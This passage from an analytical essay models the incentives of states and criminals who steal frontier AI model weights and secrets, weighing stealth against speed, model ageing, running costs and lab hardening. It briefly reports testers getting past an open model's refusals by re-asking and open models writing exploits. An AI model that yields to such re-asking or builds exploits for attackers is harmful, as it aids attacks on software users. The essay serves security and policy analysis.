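Both estimates may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, according to the post, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and their tests exaggerate the gap if those hosts run the models badly. Epoch's second caution, that companies don't always release their best models,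 matters more for theft because a thief who can reach an unreleased model may gain a larger lead than any public comparison can measure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measures how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability, which a spy agency or criminal gang might care about most. It counts from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model that matches it, so its figures already include the time the closed model spent in the lead. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

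The testers also ran longer simulated attacks. One involved 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert some 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives these longer tests less weight because it has few of them and the simulated networks lacked active defenders. Overall, the results suggest a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models AISI tested internally in 2025.

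Later cyber results don't show that the gap has kept closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. His index differs from AISI's tests, so the two figures don't prove that the gap widened. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American test of offensive cyber tasks, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

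Progress also comes in jumps. AISI saw two of the largest in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its lag figure didn't predict whether open models would repeat them. Someone who steals a model just after such a jump may keep the advantage much longer than average, but may have hardly any time to use it if an open developer is about to make the same jump.

### From a lag to a value

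The payoff formula needs a value for the copy, not a lag in months. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fresh copy brings the thief a benefit of 10 a month and that this benefit halves every *H* months. After *t* months it has fallen to 10 · 2^(−*t*/*H*) a month. Adding up all the months from the day the copy is ready gives

*W* = ∫ 10 · 2^(−*t*/*H*) d*t* = 10*H* / ln 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the copy is worth a little over 14 times *H*. In the earlier example, with future access worth 20 (*F*) and a penalty of 10 (*C*), the loud plan needs *W* above 70.

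| Benefit halves every | Value of the copy (*W*) | Quiet plan | Loud plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 58 | 34 | 30 |
| 6 months | 87 | 46 | 51 |
| 12 months | 173 | 80 | 111 |

With a half-life of 12 months the thief should choose speed, and with 4 months stealth. The choice changes at just under five months.

Nobody has measured *H*, and the lags are not estimates of it. A lag shows when an equal model arrives, but not how much the thief benefits before or after that date. Suppose instead that the copy keeps its full benefit until an open model matches it and is worthless afterwards. Its value is then 10 times the length of the advantage in months. The two plans are equal at seven months, which gives 70. An advantage of four months gives 40, so the quiet plan is better, while the eight months or more that GPT-5 would have provided give at least 80, so the loud plan is better. The measured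 lags therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, even if one accepts every other number in the example.

The table also assumes that both plans deliver the copy on the same day. A quiet theft will usually take longer, and the model ages in the meantime. If the quiet copy arrives *d* months after the loud one, it is worth only

*W* · 2^(−*d*/*H*)

Copying 10 terabytes over the slow connection discussed earlier would take about three months. With a half-life of four months, that delay cuts the quiet copy's value from 58 to 34. The quiet plan is then worth about 25, so the loud plan, at 30, becomes the better choice. A delay of only one month would make the two plans equal.

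Fast ageing can therefore encourage a thief either to stay hidden or to hurry. It makes any copy less valuable compared with future access and punishment, which favours staying hidden, but it also makes a late copy less valuable than an early one, which favours hurrying. If the benefit halved every month, the copy would be worth only about 14 even on the first day, and the thief would do better to protect the access, however slow the quiet plan was.

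### Competition between states and the danger of misuse

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez asked Nevo about stolen models ageing. Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. He agreed that ageing matters for competition between countries, but thought a stolen model might still give the thief "years of advantage". He worried more about misuse, for which an older model may still be good enough.

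The 2026 measurements don't support the idea that a stolen model would give a government years of advantage in general ability. American laboratories worry most about the Chinese government, and Chinese companies produce most of the leading open models in these comparisons. Those companies have their models before the public does, so a stolen American model would probably give China a shorter lead over its own laboratories than the lag measured for public models. Other governments can download the same models a little later.

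Nevo was speaking in 2024, when a long lead looked more plausible. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model from Mistral, came out 13 months after the first version of GPT-4 and still scored about five points lower on Epoch's index. Long leads could return. If open developers stopped publishing their weights, thieves would lose the easiest substitute for stealing. The House Homeland Security Committee thought much of China's progress came from distillation. If American companies managed to stop it, Chinese models might fall further behind, which could make stealing weights more attractive.

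Nevo's point about misuse is stronger, but it is more about how dangerous a model is than why a thief would steal it. A group that wants help with a mass killing has little reason to steal a model once it can download one that would help as much.

The safety training of open models wouldn't drive such a group back to stealing. AISI found that this training hardly hindered its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without objection.

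Attackers can already use open models for some of the harmful purposes that might have led them to steal a closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. For six releases, the model turned fixes in that interval into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wanted a model only for this purpose could download GLM-5.3 and avoid the risks of theft.

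The thief gains time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. A theft gives one attacker the model at the start of that window. If the planned attack takes three months and an equally capable open model is seven months away, the thief loses nothing as the model ages. The formula with a monthly benefit doesn't fit such a project, because one success may be all the thief wants. But a quiet theft that took six months would use up most of the head start.

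### What it costs to run a stolen model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that heavy running costs, as well as ageing, could reduce the value of stolen weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) starts from reports that training ever larger models was bringing disappointing gains, while models such as OpenAI's o1 improved by doing more computation for each question. He then supposes that the computing power used for training stays at about GPT-4's level while the amount used for each answer grows a hundredfold.

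On these assumptions, a thief saves only the cost of training a model on GPT-4's scale. Better methods and cheaper chips cut that cost by about three quarters each year. RAND cites a cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so the saving would fall to about $20 million after one year and $1.2 million after three. The thief must still pay to run the model, and Ord expects this to cost far more than training if the model is used on the scale of today's leading models.

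The training plateau has held only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computation to train as GPT-4, and Grok 4 about 24 times as much as GPT-4, though it marks the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures as speculative. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation, so computation is a poor guide to what a thief would gain. The improvements must have come partly from better data and methods, and the finished weights contain their results. To train an equal model, a rival would need those methods as well as the chips.

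Ord also assumes that the extra training that teaches a model to reason for longer costs fairly little. In the second half of his paper, he considers the opposite case, in which developers spend heavily on long computations to produce training material for new models. A thief who stole one of these new models would benefit from that spending without repeating it. Ord expects developers to do both, so his estimate of the value of the weights is best read as the low end of a range.

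Running AI models at scale can still be expensive in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. At those prices, supplying a thousand researchers at the median rate would cost a thief $2.4 million a day, which would exceed GPT-4's reported training cost in just over a month. The thief's costs might be lower, since list prices may include a profit, but the thief would also need chips, which export controls can make hard to get.

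Someone who wants to carry out a single attack doesn't face costs that high. AISI spent about $85 on each run of its long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, again at customers' prices. Nevo was right to call the computing costs negligible for this kind of use. He and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because Ord's conclusion about costs applies to thieves who use the model very heavily.

A thief would have to pay to run either a stolen model or an open one, so running costs reduce the advantage of theft only if the open model is cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, on short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The same simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also did worse. A state that planned millions of routine tasks might reasonably use the stolen model only for the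 few that the cheaper one couldn't do.

More computation can also make up for a weaker model. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computing per answer

To match a model trained with ten times as much computation, a weaker model would need 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much computing per answer. That is expensive for everyday use but may be cheap for a single important question. A thief with plenty of chips may therefore be able to match the stolen model using a weaker one before anyone publishes an equivalent. Ord warns that many methods of using more computing per answer stop helping beyond some point, and that getting past it takes considerable research.

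### Using the copy to build its successor

A stolen model might also help the thief build a better one. The thief would then keep some of the copy's value even after the copy itself had become ordinary.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) builds its scenario around this possibility. In the scenario's early 2026, a model called Agent-1 helps the leading American company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster. If China stole the weights, it could speed up its own research by nearly as much. Later versions of Agent-1 double the company's pace, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it.

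These figures apply only to better algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't supply. If *m* is the speed-up in algorithms and the two halves simply add, overall progress speeds up to

½ + ½*m*

times its old rate. A speed-up of 1.5 gives 1.25, so a thief who used the model for eight months would make ten months' progress. A speed-up of 3 would give sixteen months' progress in the same time.

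The stolen model again has to be compared with the open models the thief could download. If an open model would have made work on algorithms 1.3 times as fast, the thief's overall progress would have been 1.15 times as fast without the theft. After eight months, the stolen model would then have gained the thief less than one extra month. The research advantage is large only if the stolen model is much better at research than the open ones, or if the open ones give hardly any help.

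In a harsher scenario, a leading company has a model that does 90 per cent of AI research tasks. The company could train a significantly better model in four months and a superhuman one in another four. A rival with a fifth of its computing power steals the first model and needs 20 months for each step, or 40 in all. Without the theft, the rival would have needed 18 months to reach the starting point, so the theft brings its superhuman model forward from month 58 to month 40. This 18-month gain is far larger than any of the lags measured in 2026, but the rival still finishes 32 months after the victim because it has fewer chips.

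The copy could help the thief's researchers by writing and testing code. It could also produce training material by a method that Ord describes. The thief would let the model work on a problem for a long time, so that it reached a better answer than it could quickly, and then train a new model to give that better answer quickly. Repeating the two steps might produce steady improvement.

DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. In each round, the program chose its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, and the developers then trained it to predict those moves. The method works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. A distiller could try something similar with answers bought through an account, but the owner of the weights could tamper with those answers or cut them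 off.

Banerjee thinks the weights themselves reveal the architecture and little else, although a thief who studied them closely might learn something about how the developers made the model. He grants, however, that using the model for research could be valuable. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets already. Such a thief would have both the methods and a model that could help apply them, which is more useful than either alone.

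Evidence from the companies suggests that AI's help with AI research is real but still limited. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. The company reported no sustained doubling of its pace. That is weaker than the speed-ups *AI 2027* describes for Agent-2 and the later versions of Agent-1, but it doesn't rule out an improvement of 50 per cent.

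OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. The company says humans remain central to the research.

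OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. If they judged correctly, a team with agents and 70 chips would do about as well as a team with 100 chips and no agents. That would matter a lot to a state short of chips. However, the researchers were comparing the best agents with none, and a thief could use open agents without stealing anything.

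The same figures show how quickly a research assistant falls behind its owner's newest one. If most of the improvement came from the models, a thief still using the best March model in October would complete only about half as many of the shorter tasks as OpenAI's current agents. The copy might still be better than the open alternatives, but it would soon stop helping the thief catch up with OpenAI.

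A modest research gain could still affect the choice between speed and stealth. With a half-life of four months, the copy in the example was worth 58, but it had to be worth more than 70 for the loud plan to be better. If both plans delivered the copy at the same time, the research would have to add only a little over 12 to make the loud plan better, which is about the value of using a fresh copy for five weeks. A state with good researchers, plenty of chips and some of the victim's methods might plausibly gain that much, but a criminal gang that never trains its own models would gain nothing this way.

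## Whether the thief must come back for the next model

A thief who wants only one model no longer needs access to the victim's network once the copy is finished. Detection matters more to a thief who will also want the next model, because a victim who discovers the theft will close that way in and probably improve its other defences too. In the payoff formula, both losses belong to *F*, the value of access kept for later thefts.

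Let *N* be what the next model would add for a thief who already has this one. Let *p*(unseen) be the chance of stealing it if the first theft goes unnoticed, and *p*(hardened) the chance if the victim has noticed and strengthened its defences. Then

*F* = [*p*(unseen) − *p*(hardened)] · *N*

*F* depends on how much discovery improves the victim's security, not on how good that security was to begin with. In the worked example, where the copy was worth 100 and the penalty was 10, the loud plan was better when *F* was below about 33. Suppose *N* is also 100 and *p*(unseen) is 0.7. If the victim responds to discovery by cutting the thief's chance to 0.1, *F* is 60 and the quiet plan is better. If the victim cuts it only to 0.4, *F* is 30 and the loud plan is slightly better.

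Many laboratories could improve their security a great deal. Participants in discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised thought that many still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, leaving them open to intruders, disloyal employees and break-ins that nobody notices. If discovering a theft prompted such a laboratory to improve its security, the thief could lose a lot of future access. But if the laboratory was going to make the same improvements anyway, the thief would lose that access whether or not the theft was discovered, so *F* would be small.

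### Today's model or a better one

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence planners believe they can steal a leading company's weights, but "perhaps only once", because the company would notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model or wait for a more advanced one, but by then the company's defences may be too strong for them to get in.

Suppose the better model will be worth *g* times as much as today's, and the way in survives until then with probability *x*. If the theft is otherwise equally likely to succeed on either date, the thief should wait when

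*x* · *g* > 1

Waiting six months for a model worth 1.5 times as much as today's makes sense only if the thief has more than a two-thirds chance of keeping access until then. The table shows the corresponding monthly risk of losing access, with the value of stealing today's model set at 100.

| Monthly risk of losing the way in | Chance it lasts six months | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
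| 5% | 74% | 110 | Wait |
| 6.5% | 67% | 100 | Either |
| 10% | 53% | 80 | Steal now |

The calculation is the same for a thief who expects the victim to discover the theft. That thief will lose access whichever model they steal, so they can gain by waiting for the more valuable one, but only if their access lasts until then.

If the rates of gain and risk stayed constant, the thief would never act. When models gain about 7 per cent in value each month and the risk is 5 per cent, waiting another six months will look just as good six months from now. A real thief will eventually have a reason to stop waiting, such as a very valuable model or news that the victim is about to move its weights to safer machines. If the company announces the date of the move, the thief knows to act before then.

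Impatience also raises the threshold. Axelrod and Iliev suggest valuing a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain today. At that rate, the thief's way in must have about a 70 per cent chance of lasting the six months.

The factor of 1.5 is harder to justify than it looks, because a model's value to the thief depends on its lead over open models. A later model will usually be more capable, but if it has the same lead in months as this one, and a month of lead is worth no more than before, then *g* is 1 and the thief gains nothing by waiting.

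Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a reason to expect a much larger *g*. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China, but that stealing a model able to automate AI research would let even a country far behind start its own rapid progress. If such a model were worth ten times as much as today's, the thief should wait for it if the chance of still having access by then was more than one in ten. Even with a 10 per cent risk of losing access each month, the thief could wait almost 22 months.

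How long a way in lasts depends partly on whether the thief uses it while waiting. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that Axelrod and Iliev took 312 days, the average duration of an attack through an unknown flaw, as a benchmark for how long such a flaw lasts in use. At a constant rate of discovery, a flaw in use would have a 56 per cent chance of lasting six months, which isn't enough to justify waiting for a model worth 1.5 times as much. An unused flaw would almost certainly last that long at the low rediscovery rates mentioned earlier. A spy who reads the company's files while waiting for a better model may therefore lose the way in before the model exists. The 312-day benchmark and the rediscovery rates both predate the use of AI to search for flaws.

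### Whether there is only one chance

*AI 2027* includes only one theft of model weights, but a member of the team that wrote it said in an online discussion that whether to include another was a toss-up. The team decided against it partly because the company and the US government could quickly and fairly cheaply make a second attempt harder and, more importantly, force the thief to spend longer preparing it. The other reason was that China would be only two or three months behind after the first theft, so a second copy wouldn't be worth the greater effort.

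These two reasons have opposite effects on the choice between speed and stealth. Effective hardening favours stealth because it lowers *p*(hardened) and so raises *F*. A small remaining gap lowers *N* and therefore *F*, which favours speed, because a state that expected one theft to bring it almost level with the leader would have little reason to protect its chance of a second.

The commenter mentioned earlier, who had lost confidence in upload limits, thought repeated theft more likely. By their count, the company produces only three main models before its security becomes very good, so stealing two would mean stealing most of them. But an operation that takes months can happen only a few times in that period. The commenter also thought a second theft might capture only what later rounds of training had added to a model, perhaps through distillation. Banerjee, who raised the possibility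 that a thief would get only one chance, doubts it simply because security is hard.

Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, expects hardening to take much longer than "quick" suggests. He forecasts that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise a company from the third security level to the fifth. Most of the security professionals he polled thought reaching the fifth level would take more than six months and a great deal of government help.

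A company can make some improvements much sooner, but a thief may still have time for another attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief's chance of success falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.1 over the 12 months. A thief who could try again every four months would face chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

If each attempt took eight months to prepare, the thief could make only one within the year, with a 30 per cent chance of success. A victim who can't secure its systems quickly can still gain a lot by making every attempt slower to prepare. Dean's 12 months and the team's belief in a single theft are compatible if early measures slow preparation in this way.

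### Whether hardening can work

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term "security doomers" for people who think nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states at a tolerable cost. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that they are wrong about weights. The files are large, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them; even most researchers who use the model do not. A company could let questions and answers pass through a few closely watched channels and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. Guards and tamper-resistant chips would protect the data centre.

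His best example is cryptography. A small number of secret keys guarantee the identity of websites that billions of people visit. Stealing one could be worth billions of dollars, yet the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe. This supports his claim that people can use something widely without being able to copy it. However, a key is tiny and its owner can keep it in a vault most of the time, while a popular model's weights have to be in use on thousands of chips all day.

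Brundage thinks companies tighten security only bit by bit, mainly because they can't accept measures that halve the speed of their research or drive their researchers to a competitor. Writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in 2025, he expected this to be too little to stop the most capable states from stealing the very powerful systems he thought would exist soon. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better protection.

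Aschenbrenner describes a similar problem, in which security that slows one company by 10 per cent puts it at a disadvantage, although the country would benefit if every company accepted the same delay. He is less confident than Brundage about what companies can do alone. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model even after companies ran a crash security programme, if the theft were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner also thinks protecting weights takes years of preparation, because it needs new hardware and differently designed data centres.

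A conspicuous theft could overcome some of this reluctance. The victim could more easily justify slower research, and its competitors would have the same reason to act at the same time. The government might contribute money, vetted staff and secure buildings. The thief could then lose access to several laboratories after robbing only one, so *F* has to include what it might have taken from the others. If a company discovered a quiet theft, it might keep it secret, which Brundage points out can happen with breaches in general, and its competitors would learn nothing from it.

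### A sequence of thefts

A thief who wants several models can mix loud and quiet attempts. Suppose the thief wants three models in succession, each adding the same value. As in the earlier example, a loud attempt has a 0.7 chance of success and is always discovered, while a quiet one has a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.3 chance of discovery. After any discovery, the victim hardens its defences, and the table gives results for two possible chances of success from then on. The results leave out punishment and the risk that the way in closes by itself.

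| Plan | Average number of copies if later attempts succeed 10% of the time | If they succeed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loud from the start | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Quiet every time | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Quiet twice, then loud | 1.10 | 1.35 |

If hardening works well, the thief should steal the first two models quietly and the third loudly. There is no fourth model to steal, so by then the thief no longer needs to protect its access and can use the method most likely to succeed. If hardening works so poorly that more than about 27 per cent of later attempts would still succeed, the thief should be loud from the start.

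A thief doesn't know which model is the last one worth stealing. Laboratories keep releasing new models, which gives a patient state a reason to stay hidden each time. But a state that shares Aschenbrenner's view may think that the first model that can automate AI research matters far more than any that follows. It would then treat that model as the last one worth stealing and accept discovery. The state may therefore make the least effort to hide its most important theft, and years of staying hidden wouldn't show that it intended to remain so.

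### Why secrets reward a thief who stays

A state that loses its access to a laboratory loses new algorithmic secrets as well as next year's model. *AI 2027* contrasts the difficult theft of weights with China's constant, low-level collection of these secrets. The secrets are small, and laboratories keep producing new ones, so a state that gathers them has a reason to maintain its sources.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that extends the earlier one on weights, explains why a method can be worth more than a model. A better training method gives what the report calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to every later model. The report's example is training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole this technique before it was published would not have got a working model, but could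 have made every model they trained afterwards more useful.

A state with large laboratories has a reason for stealth that a criminal gang lacks, because it can use a stolen method itself. A gang usually can't, although it could sell what it learned.

Methods also improve fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Suppose a state steals all of a laboratory's secrets at once, then loses its sources and finds improvements half as fast as the laboratory does. To get the same result, it will need about 1.7 times as much computing power as the laboratory after one year and 2.8 times as much after two, so it could keep up only with continuing access.

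A secret may give an advantage for years, or for only weeks if another laboratory makes the same discovery. The state can't know in advance which discoveries will matter most, so it would rather have a source in place when someone makes them.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that protecting secrets was already more urgent than protecting weights. Models powerful enough to be worth a major theft were still years away, but laboratories were discovering the secret methods they would use to build them. He estimated that stealing those methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and warned that the most important ones would leak within 12 to 24 months.

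That period has passed, and the public record doesn't show whether he was right. He also expected leading American laboratories to pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked, but open models were still only months behind in 2026. Leaks could explain this, but so could distillation or independent discovery by Chinese researchers.

The three sources disagree about how well a laboratory could protect its secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks they can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the important details of any one discovery. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Brundage thinks protecting a large share of the secrets would be too burdensome, since people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that laboratories can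 make real improvements at every level of security, but that the top two levels would probably change how researchers work and might need government support.

The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts, who ranked human sources as the most serious threat. These include recruited spies and employees who talk too freely at conferences. The experts thought some methods, such as approaching former employees, were feasible even for amateurs.

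### Running both operations at once

A state might accept detection when it steals the weights but try to keep its sources of secrets hidden. It could use different people for the theft and for gathering secrets, with neither group knowing about the other, so that evidence of one operation wouldn't lead investigators to the other. This would be difficult if the theft needed help from inside the company. The planners in *AI 2027* count on help from their spies, and investigators would look first for any employee who assisted in the theft.

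Complete separation wouldn't protect the sources from a general alarm. Investigators who don't know how the thief got in have to consider everyone, and the company may tighten its security in ways unrelated to the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures such as software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour, compulsory holidays during which someone else does an employee's work, and deliberately false information that identifies whoever leaks it. The measure they emphasise most is dividing up secrets so that each employee knows only a small part. A spy who escaped detection could then still lose access to most of the secrets.

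Dean's forecast gives an idea of the possible loss. He expects about 2,000 employees of the leading company to have broad access to recent secrets in 2026 and assumes that up to 1 per cent of them are passing information to China, which makes 20 sources. Partly in response to the theft of the weights, the company then cuts the number of employees with such access to 200 and later to about 100. At the same rate, two sources would remain and then one. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of being a source, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is

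1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% for 200 employees

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for 100 employees

The state would therefore probably keep someone inside but lose at least 90% of its sources. Dean's rate of compromise is an informed guess, based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He also expects staff access to fall partly because AI systems will take over research, which would happen even without a theft.

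The sources' value can go into the payoff formula. Let *K* be what they are worth and *z* the share of that value that the alarm destroys, so that *F* grows by *zK*. In the worked example, suppose that access for later thefts of weights is worth 20 and the sources are worth 50. The loud plan is then better only if

20 + 50*z* < 33

or in other words if the alarm destroys less than about 26 per cent of the sources' value. A loss as large as the one in Dean's forecast would make the quiet plan much better. A state with few sources, or with weak laboratories that couldn't use what the sources reported, would have less reason to hesitate.

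The state could reduce this loss by collecting as many secrets as possible before stealing the weights. But it would still miss later discoveries, and collecting secrets in a burst could alert the company before the state began stealing the weights.

How the victim responds may matter more than how carefully the state separates its operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its secrets only at the second, if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Brundage also advises concentrating on weights. A company that responded to a theft by mainly protecting its weights would avoid much of the disruption to its research and still make its next model harder to steal. It would also leave most of the state's other sources in place, so a state that expected this response would have less to lose from being discovered.
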